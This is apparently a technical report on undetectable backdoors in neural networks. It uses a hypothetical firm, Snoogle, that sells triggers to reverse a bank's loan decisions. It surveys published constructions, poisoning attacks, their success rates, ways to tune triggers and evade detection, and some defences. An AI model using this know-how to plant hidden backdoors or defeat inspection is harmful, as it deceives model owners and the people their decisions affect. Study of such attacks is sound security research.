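The model will usually be less accurate on borderline applications. Goldwasser and colleagues describe the best possible predictor as $f^*(x)=\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X=x]$, the average true label among cases with input $x$. With labels $-1$ and $+1$, the probability that the true label is $+1$ is $(f^*(x)+1)/2$. If $f^*(x)=0.2$, that probability is 60%, so even the best possible predictor that sees only the application will be wrong for about 40% of such applicants.

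The true outcome helps the attacker only insofar as it predicts the model's output, and for these applicants it can mislead. Suppose the model approves everyone with this profile because most of them will repay. If Snoogle knew which 40% would default, it would activate the backdoor for them and turn their approvals into refusals. It would do better to consider what usually happens to people with this profile, infer that the model probably approves them, and leave all the applications alone.

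If the model's prediction for an application is uncertain, the application's score may also be near zero, where the random Fourier feature backdoor isn't guaranteed to work. Snoogle could then be wrong about the untriggered prediction and fail to reverse it.

### True answers, published decisions and training labels

How easily an attacker can learn the true label depends on the task. Anyone who puts a sticker on a stop sign can see that it is a stop sign, but Snoogle can only estimate whether a loan applicant will repay, because that hasn't happened yet.

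In one published attack, the attacker uses the true label of each test image. *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker who can change the labels in a training set but not the images. The attacker looks for a feature that some images already have, such as a certain background colour, and relabels a few of those images as the target class. At test time, a generator takes an image and its true label, and redraws the image with the feature. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, this succeeded 97.9% of the time after the attacker had relabelled 0.5% of the images outside the target class.

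Unlike in Snoogle's case, the attacker here needs the label to produce the trigger. He doesn't need to know what the model would have predicted, because the backdoor is output-setting. Xu and colleagues used the ground-truth label throughout and say that the extra error from estimating it is outside the scope of their analysis. The 97.9% figure therefore applies to an attacker who always labels the image correctly. They also prove that the success rate is at least $1-\delta-\epsilon$, where $\delta$ is how often the model fails to give the target label to images like the relabelled ones, and $\epsilon$ measures how far the generated images differ from those images. A wrong label would presumably increase $\epsilon$, since the generator would be redrawing a dog as if it were a cat, but they give no figure for this.

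A decision that the system has already published is better evidence of the model's output than the true answer is. A refusal letter shows the model's output on that application, even when the model was wrong. In the example, the bank refuses 190 people, 20 of them mistakenly. Using the letters, Snoogle activates the backdoor for all 190, and all of them get approved. If it used the correct answers instead, it would do nothing for the 20 people refused by mistake, and they would be refused again.

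This only works if the letter gives the decision the model would make now. A loan officer may have overruled the model, or the customer may have had a birthday or a pay rise since applying. The bank may also have updated the model. If the old and new versions agree on 97% of the relevant applications, using old letters succeeds 97% of the time, provided the backdoor still works. An update doesn't change which labels are correct, so if the new model is as accurate as the old one on the same applications, Snoogle's success rate with true answers stays the same, even if the individual mistakes are different.

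Neither a true answer nor an old refusal letter shows whether the backdoor has survived the update. Both stand in for $h(x)$, the prediction on the unaltered input, and say nothing about the prediction on the triggered one. Suppose activation now flips only 80% of decisions, regardless of whether the decision was correct. Where Snoogle activates on the strength of a true answer, and the model is 95% accurate on those applications, the success rate becomes

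$$0.95\times0.80+0.05\times0.20=0.77.$$

The last term covers customers whom the model would have wrongly approved and whom the broken backdoor failed to harm. If a customer reports a refusal, Snoogle can't tell whether activation failed or worked on an application that the bank would have approved.

An attacker can also train a surrogate on labelled data and use it to predict the deployed model's output on unlabelled inputs. The success rate is how often the two models agree. If both are 95% accurate and their errors are independent, they agree on 90.5% of inputs in a two-class task. Models trained on similar data may make similar mistakes, which would raise that figure. But a surrogate trained only on clean labelled data has no backdoor, so the attacker can't use it to test a trigger.

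Surrogates can also be a poor match for the victim's model. Xu and colleagues compared their attack with FLIP, an earlier method that uses a surrogate to choose which training labels to change, and found that FLIP was highly sensitive to whether the surrogate and the victim's model had the same architecture. FLIP is used to plant a backdoor, and predicting a model's ordinary outputs may be easier, but the finding is still a reason not to assume that any accurate surrogate will work.

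For some backdoors, knowing the model's decision on one input could help an attacker choose another. Bogdanov and colleagues construct a backdoor that lets whoever holds the key take any input and find a distant one with an unusually close output. If Snoogle had such a backdoor and knew that the bank had approved a certain application, it could in principle produce a very different application that the bank would also approve, as long as the first application's score wasn't too near the threshold. The attacker would look for an input that already gets the desired output, whereas a backdoor that flips decisions requires an input that doesn't. The distant input might not describe any real customer.

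### More than two classes

With three or more classes, "the opposite prediction" no longer has a definite meaning. The closest equivalent is the all-to-all attack, in which the target depends on the input's class. *Marksman Backdoor* (2022) gives the usual rule as

$$f(T(x))=(y+1)\bmod K,$$

where $K$ is the number of classes. *BadNets* (2017) includes an early all-to-all attack on a classifier of handwritten digits. Under the usual rule a triggered 6 becomes a 7, and a 9 becomes a 0. With two classes the rule simply swaps them, so an output-flipping backdoor is an all-to-all attack with $K=2$.

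If a backdoor shifts each label up by one, an attacker who wants the model to output 7 has to start with an input from class 6. *Marksman Backdoor* points out that each input then has only one predefined target, and proposes a trigger that depends on the class the attacker chooses at test time. With this trigger, the attacker can get the output he wants without knowing the input's original class.

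The rule is defined by the true label $y$, but the model has to infer the class from the image. *Enhancing All-to-X Backdoor Attacks with Optimized Target Class Mapping* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2025) describes two steps in which the model recognises which group of classes the input came from, then predicts the target assigned to that group. If the model misclassifies a 6 as a 5, it will probably label the triggered image a 6, and the experimenter will count a failure. An all-to-all attack that always maps the recognised class to its assigned target should therefore have a success rate equal to the model's clean accuracy, as in the two-class case.

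Published results fit this quite well. *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack* (2020) reports the following figures for its all-to-all attack.

| Dataset | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 99.46% | 98.47% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 94.49% | 93.16% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 98.93% | 98.13% |

The success rate is about one percentage point below clean accuracy each time. These overall rates don't prove that the attack failed on the same images the model misclassified. Proving that would require comparing the results for each image.

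Other all-to-all attacks succeed less often. The lowest all-to-all success rate in *WaNet* (2021), whose trigger slightly warps the image, was 78.58%, and the paper attributes the drop from its single-target results to the target varying between inputs. On CIFAR-10, with 0.2% of the training data poisoned, Wang and colleagues measured a success rate of 87.8% with one target class, 50.7% with five and 43.8% with ten. Knowing the true label wouldn't fix such an attack, because the model hasn't learned the backdoor well enough to follow the rule.

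Wang and colleagues group similar classes and give each group a target class that looks very different. For instance, the model might classify triggered images of both cats and dogs as trucks. This makes the backdoor easier to learn. It should also make the attacker's task easier, since he only needs to know that the picture shows a cat or a dog, and the result would be the same if he or the model confused the two. He needs no label if every triggered image has the same target class.

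An attacker may still prefer a backdoor with several targets because it is harder to remove. When Wang and colleagues tested six defences, the single-target attack's success rate fell from 97.4% to below 12.1%, while attacks with more targets stayed above 70% in half of the settings.

Having more classes barely changes the effect of wrong labels. With more than two classes, the attacker's label and the model's output can both be wrong and still differ. With ten classes, the same error rates as before, and independent errors spread evenly over the nine wrong answers, they agree 85.6% of the time instead of 86%.

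### The label in the attack success rate

Experimenters make a similar substitution when they score attacks, although they could look at the model's output. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, define the attack success rate as

$$\Pr[f(T(x))=y_{\mathrm{tgt}}\mid y\neq y_{\mathrm{tgt}}].$$

The condition after the bar removes inputs that truly belong to the target class, so they no longer count as successes for a trigger that does nothing. Xu and colleagues use the same convention. The condition doesn't remove inputs from other classes that the model already misclassifies as the target class. With ten classes, 95% accuracy and evenly spread errors, these make up about 0.6% of the remaining inputs, so the choice of convention hardly matters.

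With two classes, using the observed label in place of the model's output can change the measured success rate a good deal. Of the 200 applications that the bank ought to refuse, the model approves 30 by mistake, so a trigger with no effect would score 15%. Suppose a weak output-setting trigger changes half of all refusals into approvals and leaves existing approvals alone. By the usual definition, it succeeds on 85 + 30 = 115 of the 200, or 57.5%. Counting only the 190 applications that the model refused before activation would give 50%, the share of refusals that the trigger overturned.

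For an output-flipping backdoor, the usual definition instead understates the success rate. A backdoor that reversed every decision would score 170 out of 200, or 85%, because activation turns the 30 mistaken approvals into refusals. Counting only applications that the model had refused would give 100%. The lower figure applies to Snoogle if it has to rely on correct answers, and the higher figure applies if its customers bring their refusal letters.

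## Later constructions and working implementations

One of the backdoors designed by Goldwasser and colleagues used a signature checker that anyone with the weights might notice, and their others worked only in networks with a single hidden layer. Researchers have since tried to hide the checker, implement the constructions, and plant similar backdoors in image classifiers that people use. In most of this work, the key holder activates the backdoor by adding a fixed vector to the input, which doesn't require the model's output. The key holder may still need the output, or a label instead, to choose which inputs to alter.

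### Hiding the signature checker

Program obfuscation rewrites a program so that it computes the same function but its code no longer shows how. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, the 2024 paper by Kalavasis and colleagues, uses indistinguishability obfuscation, which ensures that if two programs of equal size give the same output on every input, no efficient test can distinguish their obfuscated versions. As Eggen and colleagues describe the method, the attacker converts a network into a circuit of simple logic gates (a Boolean circuit), adds the backdoor with cryptographic tools, and converts the result back into a network. With obfuscation, the guarantee that testers limited to queries cannot detect the backdoor also covers inspectors who have the weights.

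The method works on arbitrary networks, including language models. If the hidden circuit checks a signature, the key holder can activate it as in the 2022 construction, without access to the model or its output.

The main objection to these constructions is that obfuscating even modest programs takes enormous resources, which is why Bogdanov and colleagues call them "far from practical". They also object that the honestly trained models in the proof must contain obfuscated circuits too. If Snoogle delivered such a model to a bank that expected an ordinary network, the bank could see that something was odd without a backdoor test. According to Eggen and colleagues, nobody has demonstrated the method on a real architecture, so there are no figures for clean accuracy or attack success rate to compare with other attacks.

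Eggen and colleagues also describe a 2024 construction by Draguns and colleagues, who compile cryptographic functions into the weights of a language model. Someone with the weights can't efficiently find an input that activates the backdoor, but might still discover that the backdoor exists.

*Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) applies the signature construction to image classification and does not hide the checker. It also considers protective uses, such as watermarks that prove who owns a model. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so a 512-bit signature would fit in the least significant bits of one sixth of them, changing each by at most 1 on a scale of 0 to 255. A website that recompressed the image on upload would destroy the signature.

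### The random Fourier feature backdoor in code

Collins and colleagues implemented the random Fourier feature backdoor using only numpy and scipy. In their main experiment, they trained a classifier with 1,200 cosine units on 6,000 examples of 64 numbers each. The backdoored model had a clean accuracy of 68.8%, compared with 68.4% for an honestly trained one. Adding the key, which changed ten of the 64 numbers, reversed 86.9% of the backdoored model's predictions on new inputs.

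The theory promises a reversal every time, provided that scores aren't too close to zero. Collins and colleagues traced the shortfall to one setting. Their program let each feature miss an exact half-turn by up to $d^{-b}$ of a turn, where $d=10$ is the number of coordinates in the key, and it chose the smallest exponent it could, $b=1$. The errors of the $m=1{,}200$ features can add up to about

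$$\sqrt{m}\,d^{-b}=\sqrt{1200}/10\approx 3.46,$$

which is large enough to swamp many scores. With $b=3$ the figure falls to 0.035, and the key then reversed 99.8% or 99.9% of predictions, depending on how they drew the random features. Across ten combinations of input size, key size and number of features, the reversal rate rose from between 73.8% and 96.3% to at least 99.9%.

The more exact half-turns made training harder but didn't change activation. One way to draw the features is to generate ordinary random vectors and discard those that miss the half-turns. With a larger key and $b=3$, getting 1,200 vectors this way took tens of millions of attempts. Collins and colleagues derived a formula for drawing from the right distribution directly, without discarding any vectors.

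A random fake key reversed 48.9% of predictions. A fake key turns each feature by an arbitrary amount, so the new prediction is almost independent of the old one, and with two classes it differs about half the time. An attacker who only wants to disrupt this classifier can therefore get about half the effect without a backdoor.

The high rate for fake keys also suggests that the change to the input isn't small. The key has length $2\sqrt d$ spread over $d$ coordinates, or about 2 per coordinate. If the inputs have a standard deviation of 1, as they often do after preprocessing, each of the ten altered values moves by about two standard deviations. On a loan application, that could turn a modest income into a very high one.

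With any output-flipping backdoor, an attacker who relies on true labels succeeds only about as often as the model is right. If the model were 68.8% accurate on the applicants who deserve refusal, Snoogle would get about 69% of them approved, compared with 99.9% if it acted on the model's current refusals.

Collins and colleagues applied six statistical tests to the weights and outputs, and none found a significant difference between the backdoored and honest models. This is fairly weak evidence that the backdoor is undetectable. The tests check for general departures from normality or shifts in the outputs, and none is an attack on the underlying lattice problem. Collins and colleagues say they chose the sizes, at most 128 inputs and 40 key coordinates, for convenience and not because the lattice problem is known to be hard at those sizes. They didn't test a detector that adapts its queries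 or check whether the backdoor survives further training.

### A fixed pattern for any image

Two papers from May 2026 describe ways to plant backdoors in image networks that people use in practice. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* presents Sparse Backdoor, an attack that modifies a classifier that has already been trained. Such a classifier usually has an encoder, which turns the image into a list of features, followed by one or more fully connected layers, which turn the features into a score for each class. The attacker changes only the fully connected layers.

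The attacker first picks a small random set of features, about $\sqrt d$ of the $d$ available, and searches for a trigger, a single pattern that raises those features when added to almost any image. In each fully connected layer, he then adjusts the weights of some randomly chosen units so that they respond to the raised features and pass the signal on. In the last layer, he makes the target class receive the strongest response. Ordinary images hardly activate the chosen combination of features, so the changes affect them much less.

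At test time, the attacker adds the pattern to an image. The backdoor is output-setting, so he needs neither the model's prediction nor the true label. Finding the pattern requires the encoder and some sample images, but he can do this before delivering the model. In the experiments, the pattern changed each pixel value by at most 24/255, or about 9% of the full range.

The table gives averages over ten runs on three datasets. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers. ConvNet and ResNet-18 are convolutional networks, and ViT is a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches.

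| Dataset | Network | Clean accuracy before planting | Clean accuracy after planting | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ConvNet | 80.2% | 74.1% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 86.8% | 78.3% | 93.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | ViT | 97.5% | 97.3% | 99.6% |
| SVHN | ConvNet | 91.1% | 85.2% | 75.5% |
| SVHN | ResNet-18 | 94.3% | 85.2% | 80.4% |
| SVHN | ViT | 96.9% | 95.5% | 95.5% |
| GTSRB | ConvNet | 88.7% | 80.8% | 75.0% |
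| GTSRB | ResNet-18 | 94.4% | 87.4% | 60.8% |
| GTSRB | ViT | 98.0% | 97.6% | 70.8% |

The planted changes account for most of this success. With the same patterns applied, the original classifiers assigned fewer than 3% of images to the target class in six of the nine settings and at most 28.6% in the other three.

On GTSRB, the success rate had a standard deviation of 24 to 29 percentage points between runs, so the average is a poor guide to any one model. An attacker who trains the model can measure the success rate on his own copy before delivery and, if it is low, start again with another random direction. He doesn't need query access for this, and the model he delivers may have a much higher success rate than the average in the table.

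A trained network's weights follow no known distribution, so the proof of undetectability has no obvious honest model to compare with the backdoored one. The attacker therefore adds random noise to the weights he changes, and the proof compares the backdoored model with the original plus noise of the same kind. Telling the two apart is a version of sparse PCA, the problem of deciding whether a cloud of random points is slightly stretched along an unknown direction with few non-zero coordinates. Many researchers believe no efficient method can solve it when the stretch is small enough.

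Eggen and colleagues object that training wouldn't naturally produce the noisy reference model. The paper answers that the noise almost never changes a prediction, so the noisy model has no backdoor and a sound detector has to pass it. That is a fair defence of the theorem, but a bank may not mind a few false alarms. A test that rejected every model with this sort of noise would catch Sparse Backdoor and wrongly reject only models that hardly anyone has a reason to make. A bank that had the original weights could instead compare the two files.

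Accuracy can also reveal a backdoor. On CIFAR-10, the noisy reference version of ResNet-18 kept its 86.8% accuracy, while the backdoored version fell to 78.3%. The tester in the proof has access to the data, so he could measure accuracy, call any version below 84% backdoored and usually be right. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which concerns what happens as the layers grow, but the guarantee doesn't hold in any useful sense for this network at this size. The ViT on CIFAR-10 lost only 0.2 points, so measuring accuracy would be much less useful there.

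### Directions the network has already learned

The method of Eggen and colleagues uses a direction that the network has already learned. To have ships classified as trucks, for example, the attacker fits a straight boundary between the network's internal features for pictures of ships and those for pictures of trucks. The direction across that boundary leads from "ship" to "truck". He keeps its largest entries, sets the others to zero, and strengthens the weights along the resulting direction in a layer just before the output. He then merges that layer into the output layer, so the finished network has the usual architecture.

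Finally, the attacker uses up to 500 pictures of ships to find a pattern that pushes their features in the strengthened direction. At test time he adds a multiple of this pattern to the picture. A penalty on the pattern's length and a limit on pixel values control how visible it is. The attacker can accept a more visible pattern to raise the success rate.

The attacker doesn't need the model's output, but he does need to know what kind of object is in the picture, because he worked out the pattern for one source class. He can label the picture by looking at it, which is easy for a ship but may take an expert for a type of blood cell.

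Eggen and colleagues tested 16 combinations of network, dataset and class pair. They used CIFAR-10 and three medical datasets, including BloodMNIST (pictures of blood cells) and PathMNIST (pictures of tissue). They also measured how often the same triggered images fooled the clean model. The table shows six of the combinations.

| Network and dataset | Source and target class | Clean accuracy, clean model | Clean accuracy, backdoored model | Trigger success, clean model | Trigger success, backdoored model |
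|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Ship to truck | 94% | 91% | 33% | 93% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Deer to horse | 94% | 89% | 64% | 90% |
| ViT, CIFAR-10 | Automobile to truck | 95% | 94% | 91% | 95% |
| ResNet-18, BloodMNIST | Basophil to eosinophil | 98% | 98% | 19% | 96% |
| ViT, BloodMNIST | Basophil to eosinophil | 99% | 99% | 0% | 89% |
| ResNet-18, PathMNIST | Background to debris | 93% | 84% | 53% | 85% |

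The backdoor helped in every combination, but by very different amounts. For basophils in the ViT, the trigger did nothing without the backdoor. For automobiles, the trigger already fooled the clean model 91% of the time, and the backdoor's four-point gain is smaller than the measurement uncertainty. The automobile trigger is in effect an ordinary adversarial example. It would probably still work if the owner replaced the backdoored network with the clean one, which could help an attacker who can't check which network the owner is using.

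Undetectability is only a conjecture for this attack. The 2022 proof depends on a random secret direction and weights from a known distribution, and neither condition holds here. An inspector can estimate the direction, since it separates two known classes. Eggen and colleagues argue that the inspector still couldn't tell whether an unusually strong direction came from tampering or from ordinary learning, especially without a clean model for comparison. They neither prove this nor give a definite range of strengths for which it should hold.

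### Making distant inputs collide

In July 2026, Bogdanov and colleagues proved a stronger kind of undetectability for deep networks, with a different kind of backdoor. Its key is a single vector $z$. For any input $x$, the model gives almost the same output on $x+z$ as on $x$. Two inputs that are far apart but produce nearly the same output are called a collision.

The proof applies to networks that meet three constraints:

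1. The first layer multiplies the $n$ input numbers by a matrix of random normal numbers and returns a shorter list of $m$ numbers. Training leaves this layer unchanged.
2. The remaining layers together are bi-Lipschitz, meaning that they can stretch or shrink the distance between two points only by limited factors.
3. The inputs are whole numbers from a limited range, such as pixel values from 0 to 255.

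Bogdanov and colleagues defend each constraint as reasonable. Random first layers are an established way to shorten data while roughly preserving distances, other researchers have limited stretching to make networks more robust, and computers already store data with limited precision. However, the second constraint excludes ordinary classifiers, because a network that ends with ten class scores usually has to shorten its list of numbers again in a later layer, which makes some distinct points identical.

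To plant the backdoor, the trainer picks a random $z$ whose entries are all $+1$ or $-1$. He then draws each row of the first layer so that its product with $z$ is almost zero. For example, take $z=(1,-1,1,-1)$ and the row $(0.8,\ 1.1,\ -0.5,\ -0.79)$. Their product is

$$0.8-1.1-0.5+0.79=-0.01,$$

whereas an ordinary random row of four numbers would typically give a product of about 2 or −2. If every row has this property, adding $z$ barely changes the first layer's output, and the later layers can't enlarge the difference by much. The trainer does everything else honestly. At test time, the key holder adds $z$ without consulting the model.

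### Statistical undetectability

The earlier proofs rule out efficient tests, assuming that some problem is hard. The proof by Bogdanov and colleagues also rules out tests with unlimited computing power. It shows that the honest and backdoored models have nearly the same probability distribution, so no test can tell them apart with an advantage greater than about $\sqrt{m/n}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. The advantage is the difference between how often a test flags a backdoored model and how often it flags an honest one.

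An inspector can gain a small advantage, and a simple test nearly achieves the maximum. Each row of a backdoored first layer has almost no component along $z$, so the squares of the layer's entries add up to slightly less than usual. The inspector can calculate this sum without knowing $z$. With $n=10{,}000$ and $m=100$, the limit on his advantage is about 0.1, which isn't much use for judging one model. But if Snoogle had supplied hundreds of backdoored models like this, an inspector could combine their sums and probably detect the pattern.

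The limit is also less reassuring at the size Bogdanov and colleagues used in an experiment on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale pictures of clothing. The first layer turned 784 pixel values into 256 numbers, so $\sqrt{m/n}$ was about 0.57. They leave the exact distance at such sizes to future work.

The Fashion-MNIST network was an embedding model, which returns a list of numbers describing the image instead of a class. A simple classifier trained on those numbers reached about 89% accuracy. The experimenters added an enlarged version of $z$ to the images to make the changes more visible. They first made the images greyer to keep every pixel in range, which lowered the accuracy to about 86.5%. In their example, the embeddings of an ankle boot and its altered version were much closer than those of two different ankle boots. They describe this as a proof of concept. They have no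 attack success rate to report because the backdoor has no target class.

### Why a collision isn't a chosen label

Unlike an output-setting backdoor, a collision lets an attacker preserve an output but not choose it. Snoogle therefore has to start from an application that the bank approves. It also can't choose what the second application looks like, because $z$ is fixed.

Two inputs with the same label are also easy to find without a backdoor. For example, most pairs of ankle boot images would get the same label. A collision is useful only when the output is detailed enough that different inputs should give different results. If a system compares embeddings to decide whether two files show the same thing, and Snoogle could make two different files collide, the system might treat them as a match.

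Adding $z$ changes every number in a file by 1, and how much this matters depends on the kind of data. In an 8-bit photograph the change is invisible, and an owner would normally want the output to stay the same. In a form of yes-or-no answers, the change can reverse an answer, although it would also give some fields impossible values.

### Backdoor strength

Bogdanov and colleagues measure how much the key adds to what an outsider could already do. They define the strength of a backdoor in a model $M$ as

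$$\mathrm{strength}=\frac{\text{smallest } \|M(x')-M(x)\| \text{ that an efficient outsider can achieve}}{\text{largest } \|M(x+z)-M(x)\| \text{ over all inputs } x}.$$

The outsider has the full model but not the key, and may choose any two different inputs. A strength of 100 would mean that the key holder's worst collision is 100 times closer than the outsider's best. At a strength of 1 or less, the key gives its holder no advantage over the outsider.

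Under standard assumptions about lattice problems, the strength of their backdoor is at least about

$$\frac{2^{n/m}}{\sqrt{nm}\,\beta},$$

where $\beta$ measures how unevenly the later layers stretch distances. With $n=10{,}000$ and $m=100$, this is about $10^{27}/\beta$. For the Fashion-MNIST network, it is less than 0.02 even with $\beta=1$, before constants and logarithmic factors, so the theorem doesn't guarantee any advantage at that size.

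In practice, the advantage may be much larger than the guarantee. Bogdanov and colleagues tested several search algorithms on single layers with 100 inputs and 10, 20 or 30 outputs. The planted vector gave outputs between about 200 and 400 million times closer to zero than the best vector the algorithms found. However, they got this result by making the products with $z$ far smaller than the theorem allows. Honest matrices almost never have such a solution, so someone with unlimited computing power could search for one and detect the backdoor. Bogdanov and colleagues think efficient tests would still fail, but have not proved it.

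### The criticism of the lattice-based construction

Bogdanov and colleagues apply the same measure to the random Fourier feature construction, where the attacker aims to cause a large change in the output with a small change to the input. They report that the construction's strength is below one, meaning that an outsider with the weights can do this better than the key holder. They credit Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn with the observation.

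If the bank published its model, Snoogle's customers would not need Snoogle, because they could hire anyone who knew how to search for adversarial examples.

The proof that the backdoor is undetectable still holds, because it concerns only whether an inspector can tell the two kinds of model apart. The key also still works as Collins and colleagues found, even if the bank keeps its weights private and allows no queries. So a backdoor with a strength below one can be useful to someone who has only the key, while one with a very large strength may not help get a loan approved.

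The signature construction isn't affected, since its security against outsiders rests on the difficulty of forging a signature. The published success rates for the two image attacks of May 2026 don't settle whether those attacks are affected. The rates measure the key holder's success, but an outsider with the weights might do as well with an equally large change to the image.

### What undetectability leaves open in practice

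An undetectable backdoor doesn't necessarily work. Suppose Snoogle trained an honest model and called a random vector its key. The key would be useless, but no test could distinguish the model from an honest one, because it is honest. The construction therefore needs a separate proof or measurement to show that activation succeeds. Collins and colleagues' first version passed all six of their detection tests but failed to reverse about one prediction in eight.

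The proofs of undetectability also don't cover later changes to the weights, software that crops or compresses inputs, or the pattern that a fixed trigger may leave in the logs.

An attacker without query access may not know whether activation still works, but two of the bank's letters to the same customer could help. If the bank refuses an application and refuses it again after Snoogle adds the trigger, the backdoor has probably stopped working, or the bank's software has damaged the trigger before it reached the model.

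## Experiments that vary the trigger while the model stays as planted

A trigger can fail even if the model hasn't changed since the backdoor was planted, for example because the attacker made the trigger too faint or a camera caught it at the wrong angle. Experimenters study this by planting a backdoor and then varying the trigger while keeping the model fixed. Their results also show what an attacker can gain by adjusting the trigger. The attacker may be able to strengthen it, move it, reword it or, in some designs, use it to choose the output class. Without query access, though, the attacker can't find out which version works best on the deployed model.

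### Making the trigger stronger

An attacker can use a faint trigger in the training data, where someone may look at the images, and a stronger one at test time. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, tried this on a face recognition model by blending a pattern into photographs. The triggered image is a weighted sum,

$$x' = \alpha k + (1-\alpha)x,$$

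where $x$ is the photograph, $k$ is the pattern and $\alpha$ is the trigger's strength, between 0 and 1. Suppose a pixel has the value 100 in the photograph and 200 in the pattern. At a strength of 0.02 it becomes $0.02\times200+0.98\times100=102$, which nobody would notice. At 0.2 it becomes $0.2\times200+0.8\times100=120$.

The attacker in this study only adds poisoned images to a training set of about 600,000 images, and knows neither the model nor the rest of the training data. At test time, the attacker blends the pattern into an image without querying the model. The table shows some of the success rates for two patterns, a cartoon cat and random noise.

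| Pattern | Strength in training | Poisoned images | Success at test strength 0.1 | At 0.2 | At 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartoon | 0.02 | 115 | 37.3% | 83.0% | not reported |
| Cartoon | 0.02 | 577 | 93.0% | 99.9% | not reported |
| Noise | 0.1 | 115 | 3.4% | 38.5% | 68.9% |
| Noise | 0.2 | 115 | 1.8% | 53.7% | 97.4% |

In the last row, an attack at the trigger strength used in training would succeed about half the time. Halving that strength would make the attack almost always fail, and raising it to 0.5 would make it almost always succeed. These figures may understate how often the attacker's class was the model's top prediction, because Chen and colleagues counted a success only when the model gave that class a probability above 85%.

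Chen and colleagues also used pictures of glasses as triggers. The glasses were only 20% visible in the training images but fully opaque at test time, as real glasses would be. With medium-sized purple sunglasses, 57 poisoned images were enough for a success rate above 90%, while the same number gave 7.25% with large black-framed glasses. They suggest that the sunglasses are easier to learn because they cover more of the face. Wearing a different pair never worked, so the model had learned to respond to a particular pair rather than to glasses in general.

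*Checkerboard* (Yang, Huang et al., 2026) applies the same idea to a harder kind of poisoning, in which every poisoned image keeps its correct label. If the target class is "aeroplane", the attacker can add the trigger only to pictures of aeroplanes. The model could learn the class from the aeroplanes and ignore the trigger, so the trigger has to stand out. The trigger it uses is a checkerboard pattern that raises one pixel by a small amount and lowers the next by the same amount across the image.

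They arrive at this pattern by calculation, without using any images or training a model. They look for the pattern that shifts images as far as possible compared with how much images naturally vary in that direction. Neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to be similar, so a pattern stands out when it makes neighbours differ. If $g_i$ is the pattern's value at pixel $i$, between $-1$ and $+1$, the attacker maximises

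$$\lambda\sum_{\text{neighbours } i,j}(g_i-g_j)^2+\beta\sum_i g_i^2,$$

where $\lambda$ and $\beta$ are positive constants. Each squared difference can be at most 4, when one neighbour is $+1$ and the other is $-1$. A checkerboard achieves this for every pair of horizontal and vertical neighbours at once, and it also makes every $g_i^2$ as large as possible. The only other solution is the same checkerboard with its signs reversed. The calculation relies on a simplified description of natural images, and it doesn't prove that a model will learn this pattern most easily, which only training can show.

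At test time the attacker adds the pattern again, without using the model's output, and can multiply it by any factor. Each row of the next table uses the same model before and after the increase in strength. Strengths are in steps on the usual 0 to 255 scale. IN-100 is a set of larger photographs from 100 ImageNet classes.

| Model and dataset | Poisoned images | Strength in training | Success at training strength | Success at a higher strength |
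|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 20 | 10 | 95.7% | 99.8% at 15 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 1 | 10 | 74.4% | 95.9% at 15 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 20 | 4 | 37.5% | 95.9% at 10 |
| ViT-Small, CIFAR-10 | 20 | 10 | 35.8% | 79.6% at 20 |
| ResNet-18, IN-100 | 520 | 16 | 83.8% | 98.1% at 24 |

A sufficiently strong pattern might fool a model without a backdoor, so Yang and colleagues also tried the checkerboard on clean models. It succeeded at most 5.2% of the time, and making it 1.5 times stronger didn't help. The high rates in the table therefore come from the poisoning.

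A stronger trigger can't make up for a backdoor that the model never learned. Yang and colleagues tested older attacks with the same small poisoning budgets as the checkerboard attack. Amplifying COMBAT's trigger by half raised its success rate on IN-100 from 57.7% to 85.4%, but SIG's sinusoidal pattern stayed below 0.4% on CIFAR-10 with or without the same amplification. These budgets suit the checkerboard, and the older attacks may do better with more poisoned images.

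To plant this backdoor, an attacker must control some of the training data but not the training process. The attacker may still need to poison a large share of one class. The 520 poisoned images in IN-100 are only 0.4% of the dataset but 40% of the target class.

An attacker who can't see outputs has a reason to choose a strong trigger, because he won't be able to correct one that is too weak. But a person or filter may notice a strong trigger, and with some backdoors the extra strength can also make the attack fail. Adding the random Fourier feature key twice roughly restores the original prediction. *Marksman Backdoor* mentions an earlier attack in which the trigger's intensity selects one of up to four classes, so an attacker who amplified that trigger might get the wrong class.

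### Moving or altering the trigger

In *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack*, Li, Zhai and colleagues (2020) tested how precisely an attacker must reproduce a trigger. They poisoned a quarter of the CIFAR-10 training images with a black and grey square, 3 pixels wide, always in the same place. The attack succeeded 100% of the time when the square was in that place at test time. When they moved it by two or three pixels in an image 32 pixels wide, the success rate fell below 50%.

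They then left the square in place and changed the value of its grey pixels, which was 128 in training. Darker pixels sharply reduced the success rate, while lighter ones, up to pure white, had no effect on it. For this trigger too, reducing the contrast weakened the attack more than increasing it did.

The sensitivity to position may come partly from how Li and colleagues prepared the data. Training programs commonly shift images by a few pixels at random so that the model doesn't depend on exact positions. Li and colleagues did this before stamping the square, so the square always stayed in the same place. If an attacker supplied only poisoned images, the victim's training program would shift picture and square together, and the resulting backdoor would presumably tolerate small movements better than one planted by an attacker who controls training and always stamps the trigger in the same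 place.

The checkerboard is an extreme case because moving it by one pixel swaps all its raised and lowered pixels. Flipping an image with an even number of columns does the same. If the victim's training program shifts and flips images at random, the model will see both versions, and the change may not matter. Otherwise, the attacker could be presenting the exact opposite of the pattern the model learned.

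### Transforming the image as a defence

Li and colleagues turned this sensitivity into a defence. The owner doesn't know where the trigger is, but can transform the whole image before the model classifies it. They tried flipping the image left to right, and also shrinking it by a few pixels, then padding it back to full size with randomly placed black borders. Neither transformation requires clean data or any change to the model.

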